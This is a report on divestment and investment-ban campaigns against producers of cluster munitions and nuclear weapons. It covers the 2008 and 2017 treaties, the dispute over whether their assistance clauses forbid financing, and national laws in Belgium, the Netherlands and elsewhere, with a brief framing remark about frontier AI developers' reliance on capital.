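# Divestment campaigns against producers of banned weapons, and whether investors and lenders could constrain AI developers

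## What divestment campaigns try to do, and which weapons are banned

Divestment is the sale of an existing holding in a company for ethical or political reasons. Campaigners usually also ask for exclusion, a standing rule that bars an investor or lender from financing a company or class of companies. In the 1980s, American campaigners pressed state and local governments to sell their holdings in companies that did business with apartheid South Africa. Since the early 2000s, other campaigners have pressed banks, insurers, pension funds and governments to stop financing companies that make cluster munitions and, later, nuclear weapons.

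A treaty bans each of these weapons, but both treaties bind only the states that join them, and the states that make and buy most of the weapons have not joined. The manufacturers raise some of their money from banks and funds in countries that did join, and divestment campaigns try to cut off that money. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also depend on outside capital, and no treaty between states restrains them, so the record on weapons may be useful in thinking about them.

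### Cluster munitions and the 2008 convention

A cluster munition is a hollow shell filled with smaller bombs, called submunitions. It is dropped from an aircraft or launched from the ground by gun, rocket or missile, then opens in the air and scatters the submunitions. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster munitions*, each weapon holds from several to hundreds of submunitions, which can hit an area as wide as several football fields. The submunitions have no precision guidance, so anyone who uses the weapon against a tank also endangers people living near it.

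Many submunitions also fail to explode when they land. Like landmines, they lie in farmland and villages and kill people for years. Engineers have tried to solve this with mechanisms that destroy a submunition if its main fuse fails. *Cluster munitions*, a briefing by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that these mechanisms reduced duds in controlled tests, but the failure rate in battle stayed high.

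Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026), and civilians made up 87 percent of the casualties whose status was recorded. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) attributes 946 of the casualties to attacks and 117 to leftover submunitions, and places at least 927 of the total in Ukraine. The count comes from a coalition that campaigns against the weapon, but it is probably too low, since many casualties go unreported.

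Governments negotiated the ban on cluster munitions outside the usual forum, in a process that Norway helped to lead and that began with a conference in Oslo in February 2007. It brought willing states together with campaign groups and UN bodies. Several major military powers stayed away and instead joined talks under an older treaty on conventional weapons, which failed to produce an agreed text after nearly seven weeks of negotiation in 2008. The willing states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010.

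The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) forbids members, under any circumstances, to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer cluster munitions. It also forbids them to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so. Campaigners read this clause as a ban on financing the manufacturers, but that reading is still disputed.

Article 2 defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to "disperse or release explosive submunitions each weighing less than 20 kilograms", and counts the submunitions as part of it. A separate provision extends the ban to small bombs that fall from dispensers fixed to aircraft. Mines are outside the convention altogether (an earlier treaty, of 1997, deals with anti-personnel mines). So are munitions that release only flares, smoke, pyrotechnics or chaff, those built exclusively for air defence, and those that produce electrical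 or electronic effects. The most consequential carve-out concerns advanced anti-armour weapons. A munition with explosive submunitions escapes the definition if it meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
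- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, so that it goes dead when, for example, its battery runs out.

The treaty's secretariat says in a background note (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026) that the ban has no exceptions, "only exclusions". Legally, a shell that meets all five conditions is not a cluster munition, so a company that makes only such shells falls outside any investment rule that copies the treaty's wording. However, Article 3 does make a limited exception, letting members keep or acquire the minimum number of cluster munitions they need for training in clearance and for developing counter-measures.

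The convention has 112 parties, most recently Vanuatu, and another 12 states have signed but not ratified it. Lithuania is the only state to have left. It gave notice in September 2024 and ceased to be a member on 6 March 2025. James Madison University's *Lithuania's Departure from CCM Sparks Concern* (2024) notes that Lithuania had neither made nor used cluster munitions. Lithuania said it was leaving because its security needs had changed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Lex International's *Lithuania's withdrawal from the CCM* (2024) explains that under Article 20, a state must give its reasons in full and wait six months, and that if it is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, it remains bound until the conflict ends. This helps to explain the timing, because a government that wants the weapon available in a future war has to leave while it is still at peace.

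Members appear to have kept the rules. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, knows of no confirmed use, production or transfer by any state after it joined, and the secretariat reports that all 41 members with declared stockpiles have destroyed them, a total of 178.5 million submunitions. Among non-members, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Human Rights Watch. Eighteen non-members make the weapon, keep the capacity to make it or have not formally renounced it, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, South Korea, Singapore, Türkiye and Brazil.

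### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was adopted in July 2017 and entered into force on 22 January 2021. Article 1, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbids members ever to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, transfer them to anyone, or accept them or control over them from others. The remaining prohibitions, listed in the United Nations press notice *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, cover using or threatening to use the weapons, allowing their deployment on national territory, and helping others do what the treaty forbids.

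The treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, the president of the UN General Assembly said, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). Together these are more than half the world's states, but they include none of the nine that own nuclear weapons. The Korea Herald's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears* lists those nine as Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which together held 12,241 warheads in January 2025. Opponents of the ban argue that it divides states and could undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and promote disarmament, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

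The treaty banning cluster munitions helps a campaigner persuade a bank more than the treaty banning nuclear weapons does. Human Rights Watch's *Implementing the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2016) lists Britain and France among the countries with national laws against cluster munitions, but both keep nuclear arsenals. A banker in London or Paris who turns away a cluster munition maker is acting in line with national law, while turning away a company that builds missiles for the nuclear deterrent means passing judgement on government policy.

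### The campaign groups

Most of the organised pressure on weapons finance has come from a few organisations. Netwerk Vlaanderen, a Belgian group later renamed FairFin, campaigns about what banks do with their customers' money. PAX is a Dutch peace organisation, known until the 2010s as IKV Pax Christi. Both belonged to the Cluster Munition Coalition, an international alliance founded in 2003 by Human Rights Watch and others. The coalition publishes the yearly *Cluster Munition Monitor*, the source of the casualty figures above. Its counterpart for nuclear weapons is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work towards the ban treaty.

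On 29 October 2009 the Cluster Munition Coalition launched a campaign for national laws against investing in cluster munitions, along with a report by IKV Pax Christi and Netwerk Vlaanderen on who was financing them. According to Fisher's *Countries Ban Investment in Cluster Munitions*, the report identified 136 financial institutions in 16 countries with links to eight large manufacturers: Alliant Techsystems, L-3 Communications, Lockheed Martin and Textron in the United States, Hanwha and Poongsan in South Korea, Roketsan in Turkey, and Singapore Technologies Engineering. The manufacturers' four home countries are still outside the convention, but 45 of the financial institutions were in countries that had signed it, so the treaty had not cut these manufacturers off from finance in signatory countries.

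Over two years these institutions had provided almost $5.1 billion in commercial banking (mainly loans), $4.2 billion in investment banking and $11.8 billion in asset management. Those sums went to whole companies, some of which made many products besides cluster munitions, so they do not measure spending on the weapon. The three sums also cannot simply be added together, because each type of service does something different for a company.

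### How money reaches a company

Most share trading takes place between investors. If a pension fund buys a million existing shares in Lockheed Martin, the money goes to whoever sold them, not to Lockheed Martin. Likewise, the company loses no cash when a fund divests, and another investor gets the shares and the votes that come with them. Some critics object to divestment for this reason, since the new owner may care less about the weapon than the old one did. The company still has reasons to watch its share price, because a low price makes it more expensive to raise money later or to pay for an acquisition in shares, and reduces the value of managers' holdings.

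When a company sells new shares or bonds, the buyer's money goes to the company. The company never has to repay money raised from shares. A bond is a loan divided into tradable pieces, with interest and a repayment date. Many companies repay old bonds by selling new ones, so they need to raise money from investors again every few years. Once a bond has been issued, investors trade it among themselves as they do existing shares, and the company receives nothing from these later sales.

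A bank loan gives a company new money when the company draws on it. Large companies often arrange credit lines with a group of banks, and the lenders may not restrict how the money is used. A bank can then truthfully say that it has never financed a cluster bomb, even though its money pays the general bills of a company that makes them. With a bank guarantee, the bank promises to pay if the company does not. The bank pays nothing unless that happens, but the company may need the guarantee to get a contract. According to Human Rights Watch, Belgium's law against financing cluster bombs explicitly covers guarantees, as well as credit and the purchase of financial instruments.

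A bank underwrites a company's new shares or bonds by buying them or finding buyers for them, so that the company can raise money. In the strongest form of underwriting, the bank buys the whole issue at an agreed price and resells it to investors, bearing the loss if they will not pay that much. In a weaker form, the bank only agrees to look for buyers. Either way, the company receives new money, and the bank may hold the securities for no more than a few days. A year-end list of the company's shareholders would therefore not include the bank, even though the sale might have failed without it.

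Index funds are the hardest to classify. They hold the companies on a published list, typically in proportion to their market value, and nobody at the fund decides whether a particular company deserves the money. A share index fund mostly buys existing shares from other investors, so it resembles the pension fund above and puts in little new money. A bond index fund comes closer to financing the company, because it has to keep replacing maturing bonds with recently issued ones. In both cases, savers cannot remove a single manufacturer from the fund. The manufacturer is removed only if the firm that compiles the index drops it or the fund switches to a different index.

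The largest of the three sums in the 2009 report, the $11.8 billion in asset management, probably included the least new money for companies, since managing assets largely means holding securities that already exist. A sale covers only those holdings, while an exclusion rule can also cover future loans and bonds, where a refusal directly affects the company's cash.

### Scarcer capital and stigma

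Campaigners may hope to make capital scarcer for the company. Suppose that a share will pay $5 a year indefinitely. Investors who want a return of 8 percent will pay $62.50 for it (5 divided by 0.08). If many investors then refuse to hold the company's shares on principle, the rest have to hold more than they otherwise would. They may want a return of 8.5 percent to do so, which lowers the price to about $58.80. To raise $1 billion, the company must now issue 17 million new shares instead of 16 million. The return a company must offer to raise money is its cost of capital, and when that rises, some factories and product lines no longer pay for themselves.

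The argument depends on many investors refusing. Each refusal lowers the share price slightly, but investors with no objection then buy the shares and push the price back up. If those who refuse control a small part of the world's money, the price will hardly move. Even a large change in price might barely affect a company that relies on government contracts and seldom borrows. Refusing to lend could constrain companies more, since loans take time to arrange and only a limited number of banks can handle a large one. The size of the effect on real companies has to be measured.

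Divestment can stigmatize a company even if it doesn't leave the company short of money. When a respected fund publicly explains why it will not own a company, the announcement can reach people who have never thought about the company's cost of capital, including customers of its civilian products, engineers deciding where to work, and legislators looking for a precedent. Campaigns can also put pressure on banks by publicly comparing their policies. The 2009 report counted 30 financial institutions with policies against financing such weapons and put 14 of them in a "hall of fame". It listed the other 16 as runners-up because their policies had loopholes, such as leaving indirect financing untouched. Publishing such lists costs a campaign very little and gives banks a reason to tighten their rules, whether or not any manufacturer suffers.

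Stigma works only on people who agree that the weapon is unacceptable. A defence ministry that wants the weapon will not be ashamed of its supplier, and Lithuania's withdrawal suggests that a government's view can change quickly when a war starts nearby. A company with a small weapons line and a large civilian business has more to lose from a bad reputation than one that sells only to armies.

The two routes should produce different evidence. If divestment works by making capital scarce, it should affect share prices and loan terms, and the effect should grow with the amount of money withdrawn. Stigma could push a company out of a minor product line without visibly moving its share price. Such an exit is much harder to attribute to a campaign, because a board that drops a product can usually also cite falling orders or a change of strategy.

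## Whether the cluster munition treaty forbids financing producers

Under Article 1(1)(c) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, each member promises never to "assist, encourage or induce anyone" to carry out an "activity prohibited to a State Party". Campaigners argue that lending to a manufacturer or buying its shares breaks this promise. The treaty does not mention loans or shares, so whether it forbids them depends mostly on what "assist" covers.

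"Anyone" covers governments and private companies, inside or outside the treaty. "Activity prohibited to a State Party" is nearly as clear, and means that the manufacturer need not be breaking any law. *Explosive Investments* (Graf 2022) gives the example of the United States, which has not joined the convention and may lawfully make cluster munitions. Switzerland, a member since 2012, may not help it do so. A member that funds a foreign manufacturer therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out that the manufacturer's country never joined. General international law on complicity is narrower, because it makes a state responsible for helping another only if the act would be unlawful for both.

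The treaty binds only states. Article 9 requires each member to suppress the prohibited activities among people and companies under its jurisdiction, with criminal penalties. A private bank that finances a producer therefore breaks no rule unless its own country prohibits that financing, and governments disagree about what the treaty obliges them to forbid. The treaty applies directly to a state's own investments.

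### The argument over "assist"

The convention does not define "assist". Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, read in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. To assist is to help, and Graf argues that any investor helps a company to stay in business, including the part of the business that makes cluster munitions. The preamble's aim of ending the suffering from these weapons "for all time" also favours a wide reading. So does Krutzsch's standard commentary on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has almost the same clause. The commentary lists financial resources among the forms of assistance.

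Graf's best argument is that banks almost never earmark a loan for a particular weapons programme. If only earmarked money counted as assistance, a bank could fund bomb production by leaving the purpose out of the contract.

The negotiating record supports neither side. When the negotiators discussed the assistance clause, they were worried about whether NATO members could still fight alongside the United States, which had said it would not join the treaty. They did not discuss investment. They addressed the military problem in Article 21(3), which allows joint operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Common Dreams (2009) reported that Human Rights Watch feared governments would stretch this into a loophole and urged them to treat the ban on assistance as "broad and absolute". The lack of a similar exception for finance is weak evidence that the negotiators meant to ban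 it, because people do not usually write exceptions for subjects they have not discussed.

At the end of the Dublin conference, the Cluster Munition Coalition asked the states present to declare that the treaty prohibited investment, but at first none did. The legal scholars Graf cites were also cautious. In their 2010 commentary on the convention, Wiebe, Smyth and Casey-Maslen said only that such an interpretation "cannot be excluded". Koningisor compared the assistance clauses of four weapons treaties in 2012 and concluded that states had deliberately kept the wording ambiguous.

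The clause doesn't specify what an investor has to know or how closely the money has to be tied to the weapon, so lawyers borrow from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body, adopted in 2001. Under these, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knew the circumstances and its help contributed significantly to the act. Some scholars also require that it intended to help. Graf thinks a state that invests in a known manufacturer meets even this stricter test, since its intention can be inferred from its knowledge. That inference seems hasty when the company is a large conglomerate, because an investor may know about a small munitions line without caring whether it continues.

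A dispute over international lenders offers a partial precedent for judging the link between the money and the weapon. The International Monetary Fund has argued that its loans support a country's finances too generally to make it responsible for what the government then does. Development banks are more exposed to being held responsible because they pay for particular projects. Graf likens a loan to a cluster munition manufacturer to development bank lending, because the money goes to the company that makes the weapon. But if the company also makes aircraft and trucks, a general loan to it is much like an IMF loan.

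### The assistance clause in other treaties

Disarmament treaties have used the phrase "assist, encourage or induce" since 1968, but its reach has varied.

| Treaty | Whom members may not assist | Includes "in any way" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | States without nuclear weapons (a duty of nuclear-armed members) | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | States, groups of states and international organisations | Yes |
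| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1992 | Anyone | Yes |
| Mine ban treaty, 1997 | Anyone | Yes |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Anyone | No |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Anyone | Yes |

The cluster munition clause is the mine ban clause without the words "in any way". According to the 2010 commentary, the drafters were only removing redundant language, but it also links the change to the worry about joint military operations. The second explanation is less welcome to campaigners because it suggests that some negotiators wanted a narrower clause.

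The nuclear ban treaty restored the words missing from the cluster munition treaty and also forbids members to "seek or receive any assistance" with prohibited activities. According to *Stop investments in cluster munitions producers*, a briefing from the campaign Stop Explosive Investments, many states said during the 2017 negotiations that investing in nuclear weapons production was a form of assistance. The wording of the nuclear treaty therefore supports a ban on financing slightly better than that of the cluster munition treaty. But Casey-Maslen concluded in his 2019 commentary on the nuclear treaty that it forbids funding a nuclear weapons programme but contains no blanket ban on investment. Graf replies that a clause limited to funding dedicated to such programmes would cover almost nothing.

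### Four transactions

If a bank lends a manufacturer money to build a production line for cluster munitions, and the contract states that purpose, the loan is assistance on either reading because the bank knows what the money is for. Graf thinks the bank would also be encouraging or inducing production, because it lends expecting production to follow.

The two readings differ on general corporate loans. On the broad reading, such a loan counts as assistance because the bank knows that the company makes the weapon. Graf rejects any minimum sum, because many small investments can add up to a significant contribution. On the narrow reading, the loan is not assistance, because the bank's aim is to earn interest, the company may spend the money on something harmless, and nobody can trace it to a bomb. Some lenders forbid the borrower to use the loan for prohibited weapons. That condition is a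 strong defence if assistance requires intent, but a much weaker one on the broad reading, because a company that pays its other bills with the loan has more of its own cash left for munitions.

If an investor buys existing shares on the exchange, the company receives nothing, so it is harder to see how the buyer has helped it. Norway faced this question in 2002 under the mine ban treaty, because its sovereign wealth fund held shares in Singapore Technologies Engineering, whose group made anti-personnel mines. The fund's advisory commission on international law concluded, in an opinion that Graf reprints, that the holding could fall under the treaty's assistance clause. It saw no reason to limit the clause to newly issued shares, or to exempt the fund because its rules capped any holding at 3 percent of a company. The commission thought the fund's mere presence as a shareholder might lead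 other states and investors to follow. Even a holding too small to "assist", it thought, would probably still "encourage or induce in any way".

That last step is weak under the cluster munition treaty because it lacks the words "in any way". Even Graf, who counts share purchases as assistance, does not think they amount to encouraging or inducing.

A saver with money in an index fund probably does not know that it holds a cluster munition manufacturer, so any test that requires knowledge would probably not cover the saver. The fund's manager knows, or can easily find out, but chose the index rather than the company. The broad reading would probably still cover the manager. Not every national law goes that far. The Dutch ban, which Stop Explosive Investments reproduces, exempts transactions based on an index in which manufacturers make up less than 5 percent.

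### What governments have declared

Governments have gradually made the declarations the coalition called for. In September 2013, IKV Pax Christi's *States banning investments in cluster munitions* (2013) listed 26 states that had said the convention prohibits investment, or can be read that way, and nine others that had banned some forms of investment by law. By August 2017, the campaign counted 28 states in the first group and ten in the second. Graf's July 2022 count, the most recent dated one, has 38 supportive statements and 11 laws, for a total of 49 states.

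At least one of the 49 supporters is not a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The convention's *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) lists the Democratic Republic of Congo among the states that have signed but not ratified. The supporters therefore make up fewer than half of the convention's 112 parties.

The statements also differ a good deal in what they commit a government to. Ghana, Malta, Montenegro and Peru tie their view directly to Article 1(1)(c). Lebanon goes furthest, reading the clause as a ban on investing in manufacturers and in any company that finances them, so even buying shares in a large bank might be a breach. Gambia said only that states could do more by stopping such investment, and Slovenia said it had no intention of allowing it. Those two statements describe policy and hardly interpret the treaty. Many of the statements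 come from letters and emails to campaign groups, and the Republic of Congo's comes from a telephone interview with a colonel in its mine action office.

Five governments attached conditions:

- Australia told its parliament in 2010 that an investor commits an offence only by intending to help the company develop or produce cluster munitions.
- Canada said in 2012 that its bill would cover "knowingly and directly investing" in production.
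- Britain said in 2009 that its bill would prohibit "direct financing", meaning funds that contribute directly to manufacture.
- France said in 2010 that any financial help, direct or indirect, would make the provider an accomplice if it knew about the production.
- Norway said in 2008 that investment "may" fall under the ban. According to IKV Pax Christi, it added that a criminal case would require knowledge or gross negligence.

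Graf counts all five as supporters, but they would not all treat the general corporate loan the same way. A British bank could probably make one without contradicting its government's statement, but a French bank that knew about the munitions line probably could not.

Two governments declined to support the campaigners' reading. According to Graf, a 2012 Swedish parliamentary report concluded that the treaty does not prohibit investment, although the report recommended ethical investment strategies. Japan told a 2011 meeting of treaty members that there was no clear agreement on how the treaty applied to private financing, and suggested that governments keep talking to their private sectors.

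### What the declarations are worth

The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of how states have applied a treaty since making it, but only where this practice establishes the parties' agreement on its meaning. Graf quotes the rule without that condition, which weakens his case considerably. Declarations from fewer than half the members, several of them hedged, do not amount to agreement, especially with Sweden opposed and Japan undecided. Silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a response, but an email from one foreign ministry to Human Rights Watch hardly obliges the other members to reply.

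The practice of only some members can still serve as a supplementary aid to interpreting the treaty. It makes the broad reading defensible but does not bind a government that rejects it. In 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross also supported the campaigners' position, recommending in its checklist for national laws that states prohibit investment as a form of financial assistance. The Red Cross is not a party to the treaty, so its recommendation can persuade governments but does not count as state practice.

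No member seems to have formally tested whether the treaty forbids financing producers. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Vientiane Capital Action Plan on the implementation of the CCM, 2027-2031* (2026) records no case, as of mid-2026, of a member using the treaty's procedure to request clarification of another's compliance. The declarations have probably been most useful domestically, since campaigners can quote a government's declaration to it when it drafts a law.

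### The Dubrovnik recommendation

Members addressed investment as a group at their first review conference, in Dubrovnik in September 2015. According to Stop Explosive Investments, the Dubrovnik Action Plan called on them "to consider enacting national legislation prohibiting investments in producers of cluster munitions". The campaign thinks members were apparently acknowledging that such laws save lives.

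The recommendation is evidence against reading the treaty as a ban on investment. If members had agreed that "assist" covered investment, Article 9 would have obliged them to legislate, and there would have been no reason to ask them merely to consider it.

The July 2026 draft of the next plan treated investment separately from assistance with prohibited activities. Under its Action 40, members should provide criminal penalties for prohibited activities and for assistance with them by a set meeting. A separate sentence only encourages members to consider laws on investment in producers of cluster munitions and of their key components, meaning parts made for a particular weapon and essential to its working. The draft also proposed to measure progress by counting the members that had enacted such laws. These plans are not legally binding. VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions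 adopted* reports that the third review conference adopted the new plan unanimously in September 2026.

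## National laws against investing in cluster munition producers

Few countries have made it illegal to finance a cluster munition manufacturer. Belgium passed the first such law in March 2007, more than a year before governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

### Belgium's law and its missing list

Netwerk Vlaanderen started its campaign in 2003 with reports on the weapons investments of five large banks in Belgium: AXA, Dexia, Fortis, ING and KBC. In 2006 Belgium became the first country to ban cluster munitions. Campaigners could then ask why Belgian banks were still allowed to fund the production of these weapons abroad.

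Belgium's act of 20 March 2007 bans the financing of any company, Belgian or foreign, that makes, uses, repairs, sells, stores or transports anti-personnel mines or submunitions. Stop Explosive Investments' *Worldwide investments in cluster munitions*, a survey of national laws that PAX compiled, reproduces the text. The ban covers loans, bank guarantees and purchases of the company's shares and bonds. It applies to the company as a whole, so a bank cannot make it a general loan even if the money goes to a division that makes trucks. Offenders face between one month and five years in prison, a fine of €100 to €25,000, or both. Parliament later extended the ban to munitions and armour made with depleted uranium.

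The act exempts funds whose own rules commit them to following a particular share or bond index. A bank may also finance a clearly defined project of a banned company if the company confirms in writing that the project is unrelated to the weapons. PAX objects that the company can then move its own money from that project to munitions. The act's definition of financing covers only securities that an institution buys "for own account". This seems to exclude shares that a bank buys for its clients, and buying for clients is a large part of what banks and fund managers do.

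The government was supposed to publish a list of the companies concerned, along with any company that owned more than half of one and any investment fund that held their securities. The deadline was 1 May 2008, according to the Law Library of Congress' *Laws Prohibiting Investments in Controversial Weapons* (2016). The list had not appeared by late 2016, and PAX was still waiting for it in 2018.

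In May 2008 the finance minister told the Belgian senate that the missing list "obviously does not prevent the concrete application of the legislation". This is doubtful, because the act defines financing as support for "a company on the list", and a bank's duty to end an existing loan begins when the borrower is listed. A prosecutor could rely on the general ban in the act's first sentence, but a defence lawyer would reply that nobody can finance a company on a list that does not exist, and in a criminal case that reply might well succeed. Without the list, each bank must also decide for itself which companies the ban covers, so two banks can treat the same manufacturer differently and both claim to obey the law.

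### How the Netherlands reached a ban

In March 2007 the Dutch investigative television programme *Zembla* reported that the country's big pension funds, including ABP, the fund for civil servants and teachers, held shares in companies that made cluster munitions and landmines. Most Dutch employees have to belong to the pension fund for their sector, so many viewers learned that they had money in these companies and could not move it elsewhere. The programme put pressure on the large funds, which soon began to exclude such companies.

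The Dutch government was slower, preferring to leave the matter to the institutions. When the Netherlands ratified the treaty in February 2011, its implementing law did not mention investment. The cabinet agreed to a ban only after both houses of parliament had asked for one. The ban took effect on 1 January 2013 as a new article in a decree on market abuse, which put it under financial regulation instead of criminal law.

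The decree requires financial institutions to take "adequate measures" to avoid lending to companies that produce, sell or distribute cluster munitions or their essential parts, buying or offering their securities, or taking private stakes in them. The same applies to companies that own more than half of a manufacturer. According to the explanatory notes, a group could otherwise put its munitions business in a subsidiary and raise money through the parent. An institution that already has such an investment must get rid of it within a reasonable time.

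Investments that follow an index and investments in funds run by someone else are exempt if cluster munition manufacturers make up less than 5 percent of the index or fund. PAX points out that the manufacturers rarely reach that share. A €1 billion fund could legally hold almost €50 million of their shares. The exemption therefore removes almost all of the ban for broad index funds. The notes also limit the ban to "direct and demonstrable investments". It applies when an institution invests for itself, manages its own fund or carries out a client's order without giving advice. PAX thinks this leaves advised clients and externally managed money outside the ban, but the list of cases in the notes is only a minimum, so institutions cannot be sure.

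The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, supervises the ban. The standard fine is €500,000, but the AFM can double it or reduce it to nothing depending on how serious the breach was and how much the institution was to blame. It can also refer cases to the public prosecutor. Every year a group of financial firms and campaign organisations agrees on a list of manufacturers for the AFM to use. The Law Library of Congress reports that the financial sector published the original list of 12 companies, but that the AFM has not made the updates public. Institutions must also avoid manufacturers that are not on the list. Even so, Dutch banks have had much more guidance than Belgian ones, whose law is older and has harsher penalties.

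### The other laws compared

The table lists the laws by the year they were passed or took effect. If a law does not specify which producers it covers, it bans funding the weapon but does not define whether a general loan to the maker counts as funding it.

| Law | Which producers | Which investments | Which investors | How enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2007 | Makers, sellers and users of mines or submunitions; their majority owners | Loans, guarantees, securities bought for own account; index funds and separate projects exempt | Everyone | Prison or fine; official list unpublished as of 2018 |
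| Ireland, 2008 | Makers of cluster munitions, mines or specially designed components | Shares, bonds, pooled funds; index derivatives exempt | Bodies investing ministers' public money | No penalty; state fund publishes its exclusions |
| Luxembourg, 2009 | Not stated | "Financing", undefined, if done knowingly | Everyone | 5 to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to €1 million, or both; no monitoring |
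| New Zealand, 2009; Samoa, 2012; Saint Kitts and Nevis, 2014 | Not stated | Funds meant or known to be for development or production | Everyone, including citizens and companies abroad | Up to 7 years in prison (10 in Saint Kitts and Nevis), a fine, or both; no monitoring |
| Italy, 2011 | Not stated; parts included | Financial assistance, undefined | Everyone | 3 to 12 years in prison and a fine of at least €258,228; no monitoring |
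| Netherlands, 2013 | Makers and sellers of the weapons or essential parts; their majority owners | Loans, securities, private stakes; index and outside funds under 5 percent and separate projects exempt | Financial institutions | Regulator's fines of up to €1 million |
| Switzerland and Liechtenstein, 2013 | Companies that develop, make or acquire prohibited weapons, including nuclear ones | Direct funding of the weapons; shares and bonds only if used to evade that ban | Everyone | Up to 5 years in prison or a fine; direct intent needed |
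| Spain, 2015 | Not stated | Financing "by any means" | Everyone | No specific criminal penalty for financing |

Only the Belgian, Irish and Dutch laws clearly prohibit investing in companies that make cluster munitions. The others ban funding the weapon itself or leave unclear whether investing in the company is allowed. PAX knows of no loan made specifically for cluster munition production, so a law that bans only earmarked funding would not block any loan PAX knows of.

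Governments had reasons for writing narrow laws. In 2008 Luxembourg's banking and fund associations argued that a bank can never be certain that a client or a transfer has no link to cluster munitions. They asked the government to replace "direct or indirect financing" with "knowingly financing", and the word "knowingly" is in the final law. Their worry was understandable, because the minimum prison sentence is five years. But Luxembourg has no rule on how much checking a bank must do, so a bank that avoids looking into its clients may be at less legal risk than one that investigates them. A published list of producers would largely solve this problem, since a bank could hardly claim not to know about a company on it. The foreign minister proposed an ethics commission to monitor the state's own investments, but Luxembourg had not set it up by 2018.

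The Swiss law is narrower still. It bans direct financing, meaning loans, gifts and similar help to pay for the development, manufacture or acquisition of prohibited weapons. Buying a manufacturer's shares or bonds counts as indirect financing, which is an offence only when the buyer intentionally uses it to get around the ban on direct financing. Someone who "merely accepts the possibility" of an offence does not commit one. An investor who buys the shares to earn dividends therefore probably commits no offence, even if he knows what the company makes. In 2014 a motion in the National Council, the lower house, would have extended the ban to every kind of investment in such companies. The government replied that this went further than needed to stop people evading the ban, and the house rejected the motion in February 2016.

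Ireland's law covers only public money, but its rules on pooled funds are stricter than those in the Belgian and Dutch laws. A public investor must check a fund before investing and stay out unless it is satisfied that there is no "significant probability" of the money reaching a manufacturer. The law's exemption for index-based investments mentions only derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows the index, so an ordinary index fund still seems to need checking. PAX describes the exemption more broadly, as covering financial instruments based on an index. If a company in the portfolio turns out to make the weapons, the investor must sell the holding unless it is satisfied that the company intends to stop. Months before the act passed, the government had asked the national pension reserve fund to divest from six manufacturers, and the fund withdrew €27 million. Its successor had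 19 companies on its published exclusion list in 2016, including Lockheed Martin, Textron and Hanwha.

Spain banned the financing of cluster munitions in 2015 but did not add the offence to its penal code. The code provides three to five years in prison for assisting with prohibited weapons but does not mention financing them. PAX concludes that financing does not appear to carry criminal penalties. A prosecutor might argue that financing is a kind of assistance, but courts are usually reluctant to interpret criminal offences broadly.

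Across these laws, the broadest bans mostly carry the lightest penalties. Ireland directs public investors to avoid the whole company but sets no penalty, and the Netherlands relies on fines. Italy and Luxembourg allow long prison sentences but define the forbidden act vaguely. Legislators may find it hard to justify prison for holding shares in a conglomerate, whereas a regulator can fine a bank for poor controls without proving what its managers intended. Belgium attempted a broad ban with prison sentences, but its government failed to publish the list needed to apply it.

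### How many laws there are

The most recent official count of countries that ban investment in cluster munitions is 12, from the treaty secretariat's *Basic Background Information* (Convention on Cluster Munitions, April 2026). *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, from ICBL-CMC, the joint campaign against landmines and cluster munitions, counts 11. The difference is Afghanistan, whose law on firearms and explosives also bans such investment. Afghanistan is included in the secretariat's undated list, *States Parties with specific implementation law for CCM*, but not in the Monitor's count. The Monitor dates Afghanistan's implementing law to 2018, three years before the Taliban took power, so it is hard to say how much effect the ban has today.

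The Law Library of Congress described eight laws in 2016, but it covered only Europe. PAX's survey listed 11, from the same countries as the Monitor's list seven years later. So apart from Afghanistan, no country has joined the group since Spain in 2015. A Canadian senator introduced a bill in December 2016 to add an investment ban to Canada's cluster munitions act, but Canada is on neither list.

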